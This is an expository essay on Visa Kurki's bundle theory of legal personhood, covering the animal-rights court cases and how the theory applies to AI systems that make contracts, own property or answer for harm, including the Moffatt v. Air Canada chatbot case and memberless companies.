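# Visa Kurki's theory of legal personhood and its application to artificial intelligence

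## The usual definition of a legal person and why Kurki rejects it

A legal person is an entity with the status that the law gives mainly to human beings, from birth, and to corporations. Companies, states and associations can own property, make contracts and sue in their own names, much as people can. Lawyers call humans natural persons and organisations artificial or juristic persons. Western legal systems largely agree on which entities are legal persons and which, such as animals and foetuses, are not.

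For decades legal theorists gave legal personhood little attention, but that has changed. Campaigners have gone to court on behalf of chimpanzees and an elephant, New Zealand's parliament declared the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and scholars now debate whether some AI systems should have the same status. Such proposals are hard to assess without knowing what legal personhood consists of.

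Visa A. J. Kurki, Associate Professor of Jurisprudence at the University of Helsinki, came to that question through animal law. According to the Finnish Academy of Science and Letters' *Prize for the Humanities 2024 to Associate Professor Visa Kurki* (2024), he wrote his bachelor's thesis on the Finnish Animal Welfare Act. His master's thesis was on the legal rights of animals. He told the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law, in *Dr Visa AJ Kurki*, that almost everything he read for it took as an axiom that animals have no legal rights because they are not legal persons, and that this made less sense the more he thought about it. He pursued the puzzle in a Cambridge doctorate, which he completed in 2017. That year he and Tomasz Pietrzykowski also published an edited volume, *Legal Personhood* (2017), on animals, artificial intelligence and the unborn. He developed the doctorate into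 *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), his main statement of the theory, and restated and updated the theory in a shorter book in the Cambridge Elements series, *Legal Personhood* (2023).

According to Kurki, virtually all jurists until recently would have said that a legal person is anything that holds, or can hold, legal rights or duties. He calls this the Orthodox View. Whether it is true depends a good deal on what a right is.

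### What it takes to hold a right

English-speaking theorists usually start from Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, an American jurist who pointed out in 1913 that lawyers use the word "right" for several different things. Kurki illustrates one of them with Jane, who has a right to look at her neighbour's garden from her house. The neighbour has no duty to preserve the view and may block it with a tall fence. Jane's right is only a permission, which theorists today call a liberty. Her right not to be hit is different, because everyone else has a duty not to hit her. A right paired with someone else's duty is a claim-right, and some scholars would use the word "right" only for these.

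There are two competing theories of what makes someone the holder of a claim-right. Suppose Maria owes Ali money. On the will theory, Ali has a right because he controls Maria's duty and can either demand payment or let her off. On the interest theory, he has a right because her duty serves his interests, since getting money is typically good for a person. The benefit only has to be typical, so Ali keeps his right even if this particular payment does him no good.

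The theories agree about the debt, though for different reasons, but they disagree about animals. A law against cruelty puts a duty on a dog's owner. The dog cannot demand that the owner comply, or waive the duty, so many will theorists conclude that it has no right. But a sentient animal has an interest in not suffering, and the duty serves that interest, which is enough for a right on the interest theory. A newborn baby is in the same position as the dog, because it has interests but no control over anyone's duties. Kurki prefers the interest theory, but his case against the Orthodox View does not depend on that preference.

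### Four versions of the Orthodox View

The Orthodox View is really a family of definitions. In the versions that Kurki treats as most important, some X is a legal person if and only if:

1. X holds legal rights *or* bears legal duties (the Rights-or-Duties View);
2. X holds legal rights *and* bears legal duties (the Rights-and-Duties View);
3. X has the capacity to hold legal rights, bear legal duties, or both (the Capacity-for-Rights View);
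4. X is itself a bundle of legal rights, duties, or both (the Legal-Persons-as-Rights-and-Duties View).

The 2019 book has a fifth, which Folková (2024) summarises in *Beyond Dualism(s)* as the capacity to take part in a system of relations between legal persons.

The third version dominates in the civil-law countries of continental Europe, where legislators have sometimes written it into statute. Folková points out that the Czech Civil Code defines legal personhood as the capacity to have rights and obligations within the limits of the legal system. "Capacity" here means a legal status by which a legal system treats someone as a potential right-holder, not intelligence or any other natural ability. Infants have this status in full, but on this view slaves in the United States before the Civil War lacked it, which is why they could not make enforceable contracts.

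The main proponent of the fourth version was the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. He held that "human being" is a concept of biology and "person" a concept of jurisprudence, and that most lawyers had not fully worked out what this distinction implies. In his view, a person is the set of rights and duties that lawyers attribute to a human being, not the human being who has them.

All four definitions are thin, meaning that calling X a legal person conveys very little about X's legal situation. On the Rights-or-Duties View, for example, a legislature that placed a single duty on an AI system would make it a legal person, even if the system could not own anything or sue anyone.

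### A younger doctrine than it looks

The definition usually comes with the broader view that everything in the universe is either a person or a thing, which Kurki calls the Orthodox Inventory. Lawyers tend to trace this view to Gaius, the Roman jurist whose textbook of around AD 160, the *Institutes*, dealt in turn with persons, things and actions. In *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations* (2017), Kurki thinks this is probably a misreading. Gaius's discussion of "persons" covered the law of statuses, such as whether someone was Roman or foreign, free or enslaved, head of a family or under another's control. Slaves appear in the *Institutes* under both persons and things, which would be odd if the two headings excluded each other.

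The strict division came much later. Hugues Doneau, a sixteenth-century French humanist, gave *persona* a technical meaning. The German jurist Hermann Vultejus then distinguished human beings in general from persons, meaning human beings with civil standing, and seems to have been the first to claim that slaves were not persons. In the nineteenth century, Friedrich Carl von Savigny equated legal personality with the capacity to hold rights. John Austin, who had studied in Bonn, brought this vocabulary into English legal theory, but he still counted slaves as persons.

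Because the definition is a late one, the Orthodox View cannot be defended by appeal to two thousand years of agreement, though a late definition may still be a good one. The history also makes a mismatch between the definition and present-day theories of rights less surprising, since jurists had settled on the definition well before Hohfeld's article, on which those theories build.

### The discrepancy problem

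Kurki's central argument is that the Orthodox View, a modern theory of rights, and lawyers' ordinary beliefs about who is a legal person cannot all be true. He calls this the discrepancy problem. With the interest theory as the theory of rights, the argument runs as follows.

1. Whatever holds a legal right is a legal person.
2. Someone holds a legal right when another's duty serves their interests.
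3. Existing law imposes duties that serve the interests of animals, and the law of slave-holding America imposed some that served the interests of slaves.
4. Animals are not legal persons, and slaves were not.

Premises 2 and 3 imply that animals hold rights and that slaves held them. Together with premise 1, they imply that animals are legal persons and that slaves were too, which contradicts premise 4.

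The third premise is well documented. Most jurisdictions forbid inflicting unnecessary suffering on animals. Kurki cites the South Carolina Slave Code of 1740, which imposed a £700 fine for wilfully murdering a slave, even one's own. Slaves in the antebellum South could also appeal against criminal convictions. This was a right even under the will theory, because the slave could choose whether to use it.

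If we replace the interest theory with the will theory, animals hold no rights, as the Orthodox View requires of nonpersons. But babies hold none either, and every Western legal system counts them as legal persons. The Orthodox View therefore fails on both theories, since the interest theory gives rights to some nonpersons and the will theory denies them to some persons. Kurki's chapter *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, from the 2017 volume, makes the same point about birth. Most jurists hold that a newborn is a natural person and a foetus is not, yet on the interest theory a foetus already has rights, for instance against certain forms of abortion.

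The other versions of the Orthodox View are little better. Anything that holds a right must have the capacity to hold it, so the Capacity-for-Rights View also counts animals that hold rights as legal persons. On Kelsen's version, the rights attributable to a dog would themselves make up a person. The Rights-and-Duties View excludes animals because they bear no duties. But it would include slaves, who are usually classed as nonpersons, because they had some rights and criminal courts held them to duties. Infants are a more serious problem for this view, because they are usually classed as legal persons but bear no duties.

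Premise 4, unlike the others, is a collection of verdicts about cases. Kurki calls these extensional beliefs, meaning beliefs about which entities a term covers. According to the 2019 book's *Introduction*, his method is a version of reflective equilibrium, in which one adjusts general principles and firm particular judgments to each other until they fit. Any verdict can be revised under this method, but a definition of "legal person" is supposed to make sense of how lawyers use the category, and a definition that gets animals, slaves or babies wrong does this poorly. Kurki therefore gives up the first premise.

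### A chimpanzee in New York

In December 2014, an intermediate appeal court in New York relied on one of these definitions when it denied a writ of habeas corpus for Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owners kept him on their property in Gloversville. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation that litigates for animals, had sought the writ, which lets a "person" in detention challenge its legality. The statute does not define "person". Peters (2014) wrote in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* that legal personhood "has consistently been defined in terms of both rights and duties". The court reasoned that chimpanzees cannot bear duties or answer for what they do, so it would be inappropriate to give them the rights of human beings. This reasoning rested on a version of social contract theory, in which society extends rights in exchange for a willingness to accept responsibilities.

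Wise, the lawyer for Tommy the chimpanzee, criticized the ruling in *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood* (2017). One of his complaints, as Kurki reports it, is that many of the scholars the court cited for "rights and duties" in fact endorse "rights or duties". The difference decides the case, because Tommy is not a person if personhood requires both. By the same definition, a baby is not a person either, at least if babies cannot bear legal responsibilities.

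That last assumption is debatable, because an infant who inherits a house can owe tax on it, which a guardian will pay. But a legislature could also give a chimpanzee duties that a guardian can carry out, so counting the infant as a duty-bearer on this basis removes the reason for excluding Tommy.

Peters addressed the difficulty in a footnote, conceding that some humans are less able than others to bear duties but arguing that human beings "collectively" have a unique ability to do so. Peters added that the decision should not limit anybody's rights. This protects the infant by changing the test from whether the individual has rights and duties to whether the individual belongs to a species whose members generally do.

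In 2018 New York's highest court declined to hear a later appeal for Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. Fahey (2018), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*, agreed with the refusal but wrote separately to stress that it was not a ruling on the merits. Fahey observed that infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties either, yet nobody thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for one's own child. This left the lower courts' reasoning with only the premise that a chimpanzee is not human. Fahey would have asked whether the animal has the right to liberty that habeas corpus protects, rather than whether it fits the definition of a person.

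The objection has since become standard. In a brief for Happy, an elephant, the Harvard professor Laurence Tribe argued that legal personhood cannot be equated with the capacity to bear duties (Tribe 2020). The Center for Animal Law Studies counts four American animal-personhood trials in which lawyers cited Kurki's work, including two in which it appeared in briefs by Tribe. The objection has not prevailed in New York, whose highest court ruled against Happy in 2022.

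Near the end of the 2014 opinion, Peters argues that rejecting a "rights paradigm" does not leave animals defenceless, because New York already makes it a crime to torture an animal or kill it without justification, to abandon it in a public place, to transport it cruelly, and to impound it without giving it food. An interest theorist would count these protections as rights. The list therefore supports the third premise of the discrepancy problem, even though Peters denies that animals have rights.

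### Degrees, and a person whom anyone may kill

Kurki doubts that two categories, person and non-person, are enough, so even a definition that sorted every entity correctly between them would not satisfy him. American slaves were property for most purposes but persons for the purpose of prosecution. Married women in England lived for centuries under coverture, a doctrine that merged much of a wife's legal status into her husband's. He became the outright owner of her moveable goods but needed her consent to dispose of her land. Women reached full legal personhood in steps over a long time, which a yes-or-no definition cannot describe, because it implies that they either were legal persons all along or became legal persons on a particular day.

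Some cases also don't fit the Orthodox Inventory. Kurki argues that medieval outlaws, whom the law had ceased to protect, were neither persons nor anyone's property, because a court would have neither forbidden nor enforced the sale of an outlaw. A business corporation is both, since it owns things and has owners itself, though one can argue that shareholders strictly own only the stock.

Kurki also objects that the Capacity-for-Rights View relies on an idea from private law, a general capacity for rights, that has no use in criminal law. In private law, people acquire rights and duties by making bargains and causing injuries, so the law has to specify who can take part. In criminal law, if the interest theory is correct, X has a right not to be killed once a legislature makes it murder to kill X. A separate declaration that X "can hold rights within criminal law" would add nothing.

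Kurki tests the usual definition by imagining Solveig, who can own property and enter into contracts, but whom anyone may hit or kill without legal consequences. She has the capacity for rights and actually holds some, yet Kurki says that calling her a legal person would be "at least somewhat strange". The example is brief and rests on intuition, but Solveig's status clearly lacks something that lawyers expect legal personhood to include. Kurki infers that legal personhood consists partly of the capacity for certain rights and partly of actually holding certain others, such as protection against violence.

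### What a defender might say

The most obvious way to resist this argument is to deny the third premise by arguing that cruelty laws protect public morals, and that people owe the duties under them to the community and not to the animal. The South Carolina code lends this some support. The preamble to its fine for murder condemns cruelty as unbecoming in Christians and odious to anyone with a sense of virtue, but does not mention the slave's own claim to live. However, the interest theory, as Kurki states it, considers whose interests a duty typically serves, not the legislators' motives. If a parliament banned the beating of children purely to have fewer criminals in twenty years' time, children would still have a right not to be beaten. If motives were decisive, children's rights would depend on the wording of preambles. Kurki does restrict rights to beings that matter for their own sake,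 but sentient animals pass that test. The premise is still open to dispute. In *Shaving Ockham*, a 2021 review of Kurki's book, Fasel remarks that the finding that animals already have legal rights is "not beyond controversy".

A legislature can also settle the matter by decree. Folková notes that the Czech code allows only persons to have rights, so a Czech lawyer may say that cruelty laws protect animals without giving them rights. This is correct as a description of Czech usage, but as an explanation it has the circularity that bothered Kurki as a student: animals have no rights because they are not persons, and not being a person means being unable to have rights. The duty not to torture a dog also remains the same under the code's definition.

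One could also accept the conclusion and say that animals have always been legal persons. This is consistent, but it makes the term uninteresting, because Tommy would already have been a legal person when his case reached court and the judges would still have had everything to decide.

A better reply is that only weighty rights make their holder a legal person. According to Fasel, the animal-law scholar Gary Francione grants that a simple application of Hohfeld gives animals "all sorts of rights". But Francione holds that a true right is a barrier that others may not cross merely because they would benefit, and that welfare laws rarely create such barriers. Kurki concedes that a thicker notion of rights fits the extensional beliefs much better, and Fasel bases a rival definition on it. However, anyone who gives this reply accepts that holding just any right does not make a legal person, and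 must still settle which rights do and how many are needed.

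## Legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties

Kurki borrows a model from property law to explain which rights make a legal person. In a 1961 essay, the Oxford jurist A. M. Honoré broke ownership down into a list of "incidents". An owner can typically possess the thing, use it, decide who else may use it, take the income from it and sell it. Ownership also has burdens, such as a duty not to use the thing harmfully. An owner need not have every incident. For example, a landlord who lets a flat for ten years gives up possession and use for that time but still owns the flat.

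On Kurki's Bundle Theory, a legal person holds a large number of particular rights and duties, the incidents of legal personhood. Someone can hold a few of them without being a legal person. Kurki calls legal personhood a cluster property, which means that something has it when it has enough of the features on a list, although it need not have any particular one. He has good reason not to make a single incident decisive. An infant cannot make contracts, a company has no body to protect, and investors can buy and sell companies, yet lawyers call both legal persons without hesitation.

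Other scholars had already suggested that legal personhood requires more than a single, isolated right. Jonas-Sébastien Beaudry, for example, described personhood as a "golden ticket". Kurki believes that his theory is the only thoroughly developed alternative of this kind to the Orthodox View. Fasel notes that there were earlier bundle theories of legal personhood, but ranks Kurki's among the most rigorous.

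### The incidents

Passive incidents, unlike active ones, require no ability to act. Kurki divides them into substantive incidents, which determine how others must treat the holder, and remedy incidents, which determine what the holder or a representative can do when others fail to treat the holder that way.

| Group | Incident | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, substantive | Fundamental protections | The law protects the holder's life, liberty and bodily integrity |
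| Passive, substantive | Special rights | The holder can benefit from rights that arise from particular dealings, such as a contract |
| Passive, substantive | Capacity to own property | The holder can be an owner |
| Passive, substantive | Insusceptibility to being owned | Nobody can own the holder |
| Passive, remedy | Standing | The holder can be a party before courts and other officials |
| Passive, remedy | Victim status | Criminal law can treat the holder as the victim of a crime |
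| Passive, remedy | Capacity to undergo legal harms | The law can recognise an injury to the holder as one that calls for compensation |
| Active | Legal competences | The holder can exercise the other incidents without a representative, for example by entering into contracts |
| Active | Legal responsibility | The holder can be liable under criminal law, tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) and other rules |

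The list mixes rights the holder already has, such as protection of life, with capacities to acquire more rights, such as the capacity to own property.

### An infant and an adult

Kurki illustrates the passive incidents with an infant, Mari. If someone injures her, the injury infringes her right to bodily integrity, which is a substantive incident. The remedy incidents then apply. The law can recognise the injury as harm to Mari, so the person who injured her may owe her compensation, and a representative can sue in her name. If the injury is serious enough, Mari may also be the victim of a crime. An animal welfare statute gives a dog some protection against injury but usually none of these remedies. If a stranger hurts the dog, any claim for damages normally belongs to its owner.

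Kurki illustrates the active incidents by comparing Mari with an adult, whom he again calls Solveig, though this Solveig has the full protection of the law. Unlike Mari, she can manage her own rights and duties, and courts can hold her responsible for what she does. Both require a degree of agency, since nobody can use contracts without some understanding of what a contract is.

Most children are somewhere between Mari and Solveig. The law gives them active incidents gradually, beginning with a right to be heard in decisions that affect them, and starts to hold them responsible to some extent. Kurki calls their position dependent legal personhood and the adult's independent legal personhood. A theory that treats these incidents as separable can easily describe this progress, because the law can add one without the rest.

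### Things, and people who are neither

Kurki defines a legal thing as anything someone can own. Because ownership is a bundle, legal thinghood is a cluster property, as legal personhood is. How far an entity is a legal person does not determine how far it is a legal thing, so a company can be both.

Medieval outlaws were neither legal persons nor property. According to Kurki's table, they still could not be owned, which is one incident of legal personhood. This benefited them very little, which somewhat supports the claim that a single incident is not enough to make someone a legal person.

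### Mary and Mary Inc.

Corporations raise a further difficulty. Freeing a slave changed the legal status of a human being who already existed, but when a company sets up a subsidiary to hold some of its assets, nothing that already existed seems to become a legal person. Lawyers use the term "legal personhood" in both situations, so Kurki calls it "systematically ambiguous", a phrase he takes from Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi's review of his 2019 book (*Modern Law Review*, 2020).

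Kurki separates the legal person from the legal platform. A legal person is an entity that has legal personhood, such as a human being. A platform is a legal construct, a bundle of rights and duties through which someone acts in law. If Mary owns a one-person company called Mary Inc., she is one human being with two platforms, "Mary" and "Mary Inc.", and can act under either.

According to Kurki, a platform has three central features. It has a name, so that others know which set of rights and duties they are dealing with. It is integrated, meaning that its rights and duties affect one another, so if a debt to one creditor bankrupts Mary Inc., the company's other creditors are affected. And it is separate from other platforms, so the creditors of Mary Inc. cannot take Mary's personal savings.

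Separateness comes in degrees, and in this case it works in only one direction. Mary's personal creditors can typically recover from Mary Inc. because she owns the company. A fourth feature of corporate platforms is that they can usually be transferred to a new owner. Mary can sell Mary Inc., but she keeps the platform "Mary" for life.

Kurki also applies this distinction to Hans Kelsen's view that a person is simply a set of rights and duties. Kurki thinks this view describes the platform but fails as an account of the person, because it leaves out whoever holds the rights and duties.

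Platforms also help with a question the previous section left open, whether a baby who inherits a house bears the duty to pay tax on it. Many civil lawyers would say the baby does, even though a guardian has to pay. Kurki objects that a duty should fall on whoever must do something, and nobody expects anything of the baby. He imagines an infant, Lauri, with a guardian, Maria. The house and the tax duty are both in Lauri's platform. Lauri benefits from the platform, while Maria administers it and bears the duties in it as long as she is his guardian. If someone else takes over, the duties pass to the new guardian. Kurki suggests calling them "proxy duties".

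This account explains well who has to act, but it fits less well with who bears the cost, since a guardian would normally pay the tax out of Lauri's money. A civil lawyer could fairly reply that a debt payable from Lauri's assets is Lauri's debt. Under either description, Lauri lacks active legal personhood, because he neither makes decisions nor is held responsible for them.

### How many incidents are enough?

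Under the Bundle Theory, whether X is a legal person depends on how many incidents X has and which ones, and Kurki draws no exact line. On the Orthodox View, one right may be enough. Kurki concedes that the Orthodox View is easier to explain and sets clearer boundaries. But he argues, in a passage from his 2019 book that Fasel quotes, that a simpler explanation is better only if other things are equal, and that here they are not because the Orthodox View misses too much.

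The theory's vagueness about who is a legal person is reasonable where the law itself is unclear. A married woman under coverture had some incidents of legal personhood and lacked others, so a sharp answer about her status would be invented. The vagueness also causes little trouble in ordinary cases, because human adults and companies have all or nearly all of the incidents. It matters more for entities that have only some of them, as chimpanzees and AI systems would if a legislature gave them two or three.

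The journal *Revus* published a *Symposium on the theory of legal personhood* (2021) with six contributions on Kurki's book and a rejoinder by him. In one contribution, *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*, Siltala (2021) objects that the book leaves out a key issue, namely what we need the concept of legal personhood for. This question is especially hard for the Bundle Theory, because if lawyers must find out which incidents X has before they can call X a legal person, they learn nothing new about X's rights by calling X one.

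Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2022), in *A Conceptual Framework for Legal Personality and Its Application to AI*, give the concept a larger role. They treat legal personality as a doctrinal category that links factual preconditions to legal effects. They therefore ask what makes the law count an entity as a person, what consequences follow, and what reasons justify attaching those consequences to those conditions. Kurki's table mainly addresses the second question. It lists what legal persons have, but not what makes an entity a legal person or why the law grants that status.

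Kurki agrees that legal personhood is usually a conclusion that lawyers draw from an entity's rights and duties. But he adds that the law also has narrower categories, such as "natural person" and "limited liability company", each of which comes with a fixed set of incidents. A judge who knows that X is a natural person can infer that, barring an exception, X has standing and can acquire property. Birth triggers these incidents, and no one needs to go through them one by one.

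That reply also bears on a later criticism by Hermansson (2023). *Structuring Concepts of Legal Personhood* argues that the cluster account is untenable because legal personhood in actual law does not have that structure, and proposes a "dual structured" concept to keep the benefits of the older definitions without their main defects. The criticism has some force, since a newborn does not become a legal person by collecting incidents until there are enough. The Bundle Theory explains what the law's ready-made packages of incidents have in common more convincingly than it explains how the law assigns them.

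### Fundamental rights as a simpler test

Fasel thinks that most of this complexity is unnecessary. Some animal lawyers distinguish weighty rights from thin ones, and Fasel turns this distinction into a definition, the Fundamental Rights View, on which a legal person is whatever holds fundamental legal rights. Fundamental rights consist of a complex set of legal protections, guard the holder's basic interests in a way that competing interests cannot easily override, and give the holder or a representative standing to enforce them in court.

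This definition handles many of the cases that are problems for the Orthodox View. Human beings have fundamental rights from birth, so infants are legal persons. Animals and foetuses generally have only thin rights, as slaves did, so they fall outside the definition. Fasel notes that many jurisdictions give corporations certain fundamental rights, such as the right to property.

Corporations are nevertheless the weak point. Kurki says, generalising greatly, that in Europe they are typically not subjects of fundamental rights law. This goes too far, because the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person". But that wording does not help Fasel much either, because it gives the right to companies that are already legal persons, so the right cannot be what makes them legal persons. If Europe repealed the protocol, companies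 would still own property, make contracts and sue, and lawyers would still call them legal persons.

The proposal is also less simple than it first appears. Strong protection of basic interests and standing together form a small bundle, and both are in Kurki's table. Fasel also sets duties aside, so the definition does little to explain the difference between Mari and the adult Solveig. The view allows for that difference because it does not require everyone to have the same rights, but the active incidents explain it.

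Fasel suspects that the Fundamental Rights View may best describe legal personhood in public law, and that the Orthodox View might apply in private law. This position is more cautious than proposing a single rival definition. It also raises a different objection, that legal personhood may not be a single thing that one theory can describe.

### Legal persons and legal subjects

Kurki describes legal personhood as a single bundle with passive and active parts. Fasel prefers to recognize several kinds of legal personhood, which overlap in places but need not share any feature. Courts sometimes seem to treat legal personhood this way. In 2013 an Oregon court held that a horse was a "person" under a doctrine that lets police enter property in an emergency. In 2020 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court considered a citizens' initiative for fundamental rights for primates. It found that the Civil Code's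 definition of legal persons did not govern all of Swiss law, so the definition did not rule out the initiative.

Kurki can describe such cases without calling the horse or the primate a legal person, because he distinguishes legal subjects from legal persons. He draws on the Polish legal theorist Tomasz Pietrzykowski, who had proposed a separate status for "non-personal subjects of law". In the general sense, a legal subject is any entity that holds legal rights or duties. An entity can also be a subject of a particular area of law. A dog is not a subject of contract law, but Mari and Solveig both are, because both can be parties to a contract and to a lawsuit over it, though only Solveig can decide to make the contract or to sue.

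Kurki finds that Finnish criminal law protects the interests of four groups: human beings, artificial persons, foetuses and nonhuman animals, such as dogs. He thinks having protected interests is one of six ways to be a subject of that law. The other five are being able to commit crimes, to consent to what would otherwise be a crime, to have the procedural status of a victim, to be a defendant, and to make decisions in the proceedings. Even a human being can be a subject in some of these ways but not others. For example, a defendant who has become mentally unsound by the time of the trial can still be convicted in Finland if they were of sound mind when they committed the crime.

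Kurki's 2019 book already used this distinction to describe animals that have rights but are not persons. In 2023 he presented it as "at least a partial compromise" with his opponents, in which formal definitions such as the Orthodox View explain what a legal subject is and the Bundle Theory explains what a legal person is. This suits the civil-law tradition, where the usual words for a legal person, such as the German *Rechtssubjekt*, literally mean a subject of law or of rights.

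Fasel objects that civil lawyers treat the two terms as synonyms, so the compromise asks them to change a long-standing usage. Fasel also does not see what anyone gains by it. Kurki would have preferred to call Tommy the chimpanzee a "subject of habeas corpus" if the New York courts had freed him, but allowed that "legal person for the purposes of habeas corpus" would not be misleading. Lawyers and courts in the chimpanzee cases already used similar phrases without difficulty.

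The compromise concedes that the Orthodox View correctly defines a real legal category, and holds that the mistake was to treat this category as the one that includes infants and excludes dogs. Much of the remaining disagreement between Kurki and a civil lawyer who accepts both categories is about words. Kurki also moves towards Fasel's pluralism when he writes that legal personhood can be seen as having a specific subject status in various areas of law. On that description, the bundle consists of the statuses that a pluralist would list separately.

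Kurki still holds that the statuses belong together. According to Fasel, the 2019 book justifies this by saying that the incidents are functionally interconnected in Western legal systems, without settling what their function is. But incidents can depend on one another without serving a single purpose. Mari's property would be of little use to her if nobody could sue the person who took it, and a right to sue would be of little use if the law recognised no harm to her. This interdependence is a good reason to give the whole bundle one name, but a weaker reason to withhold that name from a chimpanzee with a right to liberty and a representative who can enforce it, since those two incidents also support each other and can function without the rest.

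## AI systems that make contracts, own property and answer for harm

In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of his 2019 book, Kurki aims to give the debate over whether AI systems should be legal persons "a structure and framework", without taking a side. He first separates three contexts in which the question comes up, because each involves different incidents of legal personhood.

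The ultimate-value context is about whether an AI system matters for its own sake, as a child does, and should therefore have some of the protections children have. The responsibility context is about who answers for harm, for example when a self-driving car hits someone. The commercial context is about AI systems that buy, sell and own things. Kurki later added the question of whether an AI system could own the copyright in a picture it made.

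The contexts overlap, since a car can only pay compensation if it owns something. A legislature could let an AI system trade in its own name simply because this is efficient, without supposing that the system matters morally. According to Kurki, an AI system without ultimate value could not be a purely passive legal person, as an infant is. It could be a legal person only if it could bear duties or exercise legal competences.

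### Contracting without understanding

Kurki uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance to answer the objection that software cannot make a contract because it does not understand what it is agreeing to. Taking this stance means treating something as having beliefs, goals and intentions when this best explains what it does. *Voiko tekoäly olla oikeussubjekti?* (Kurki 2018), a Finnish article on whether an AI can be a legal subject, gives the example of a drinks machine that takes a coin and delivers nothing. It makes more sense to look for a fault in the machine than to suppose that it is cheating customers to raise its profits. A company is different because it has goals and a strategy that show in its conduct, whether or not it has a mind.

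A contract with an AI system requires that the other party can rely on the system to adjust its later behaviour to the terms. The system does not need to experience anything. Kurki allows that a moral contract might require mental states, but he thinks a legal one certainly does not. The law's treatment of companies supports his view, since courts enforce their contracts without asking whether a company feels anything.

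The argument covers only systems that behave reliably enough. In 2018 Kurki doubted that the share-trading algorithms of the time were that reliable, and he believed no existing AI system met any of his conditions for being a legal subject. By 2023 he was calling AI personhood "a very real and imminent prospect". He now leads a project on agency in law, funded by the European Research Council from 2024 to 2028.

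### Why "tool, representative or person" is too coarse

Writers on AI and commerce often distinguish three ways for the law to treat an AI system. If it is a tool, like a word processor, a contract normally binds its owner even when a programming error has left out an important clause. If it is a representative, the contract may not bind the owner when the system has exceeded its authority. If it is a legal person, it has "rights and duties of its own", which is the Orthodox View of legal personhood.

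Kurki objects that this scheme conflates whether the AI system's platform is separate from its owner's (separateness) with how far the law treats the system's acts as its own (independency). A teenager's savings can be separate without her being fully independent. Her father's creditors cannot take the money, so it is separate from his, but as her guardian he has some say in how she spends it.

In 2019 Kurki distinguished three levels of each, and defined independency mainly by the power to make contracts and similar transactions. In 2023 he split independency in two, so that the grid also covers responsibility for harm:

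| Dimension | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separateness | Unity: the AI system has no legal platform apart from its owner's | Partial separation: its platform is partly separate, and someone can revoke the arrangement | Total separation: its platform is completely separate and nobody can revoke it |
| Independency of competences | Assimilation: its transactions count as the owner's or operator's | Dependency: someone can, for example, cancel its contracts afterwards | Independency: it needs nobody's approval |
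| Independency of responsibility | Assimilation: its "acts" count as the owner's or operator's | Partial responsibility: it answers for harm in some cases | Full responsibility: it answers in virtually all cases |

The 2019 grid had only the first two rows. Adding the third improves it, because the law can give an entity responsibility without competences, as the American South did with slaves. A legislature could also do the reverse, and let an AI system make binding contracts while its owner pays for any injuries it causes. Even full responsibility has exceptions, since the law could still require fault, and someone who tricks the system into causing harm may have to answer for it.

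### A trader that loses ten million

Suppose an AI trader controls 2 million euros and, by trading on credit, runs up debts of 10 million euros to other firms. Who must pay the debts depends on the legal arrangement.

| The AI trader is | Separateness | Independency of competences | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's tool | Unity | Assimilation | The bank owes all 10 million |
| The bank's representative | Unity or partial separation | Dependency | The bank owes 10 million if the AI kept within its authority. If it did not, the bank may owe nothing |
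| In charge of a subsidiary that the bank can close | Partial separation | Dependency or independency | The subsidiary pays 2 million and its creditors lose 8 million |
| In charge of a company with no members | Total separation | Independency | The company pays 2 million and its creditors lose 8 million |

According to Kurki, banks already use trading software under the first arrangement. Most trades happen too fast for anyone to intervene, but the software makes them in the bank's name and the bank is bound by them. The bank may be able to sue the software's designer.

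When the AI system acts as a representative, some of the risk moves to the other firms. If the trades were unauthorised and the bank is not bound, those firms might want to claim against the system itself. They could do so only if the law made the system liable and let it own property, and even then they would recover at most the 2 million. Kurki therefore does not give the representative a single level of separateness.

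The subsidiary counts as dependent if its board can cancel large trades afterwards. If the bank has given up interfering in individual trades, the AI system is independent in its competences, though the bank can still end the arrangement. Creditors do equally badly with the subsidiary and the memberless company, at least if no court makes the bank pay for abusing the corporate form. But the bank owns the subsidiary, so it loses its investment and would have kept any profit, whereas nobody owns the memberless company or can close it down as its owner.

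*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case, belongs in the first row. A chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to give him the discount. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that idea, treated the chatbot as part of the website and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

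Kurki's two books predate the case, and the tribunal did not use his categories, but the grid fits the ruling well. The chatbot had no platform of its own, and its statements counted as the airline's, so the case combines unity with assimilation. In the grid's terms, the suggestion that the tribunal rejected was flawed because it combined full responsibility with no separate assets, which would have left Moffatt with a claim against something that could not pay.

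### A company with no members

The last row of the example comes from Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, who argued in 2015 that existing US law might already let an AI system control a company that nobody owns. His scheme has three steps:

1. A contract can attach legal consequences to the state of almost any process, such as the temperature on a given day or the behaviour of a dog. It can therefore also attach them to the output of an algorithm.
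2. The members of a US limited liability company can, if they all agree, reorganise it as they like and even abolish its board. A founder can therefore sign an agreement that the company will take whatever legal actions the AI system determines.
3. The founder then withdraws. Under the uniform act on such companies, one can exist without members for up to ninety days, to allow for events such as the death of a sole owner. Bayern argues that this limit is only a default, which the founder can waive in advance.

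Kurki treats this as a thought experiment and does not vouch for it as a reading of American law. He is interested in when the AI system becomes a legal person. He thinks it is not yet one while the bank still owns the company, and he compares this stage to the *peculium* of ancient Rome. A Roman master could let a slave manage a fund and use it to make contracts and run a business. The master owned whatever the slave acquired, could take the fund back at will, and was liable to the slave's creditors only up to the fund's value. In effect, the master had created a separate legal platform for a slave he still owned. An AI system that runs a bank's subsidiary is in much the same position, and Kurki regards the subsidiary as an extension of the bank's legal personhood.

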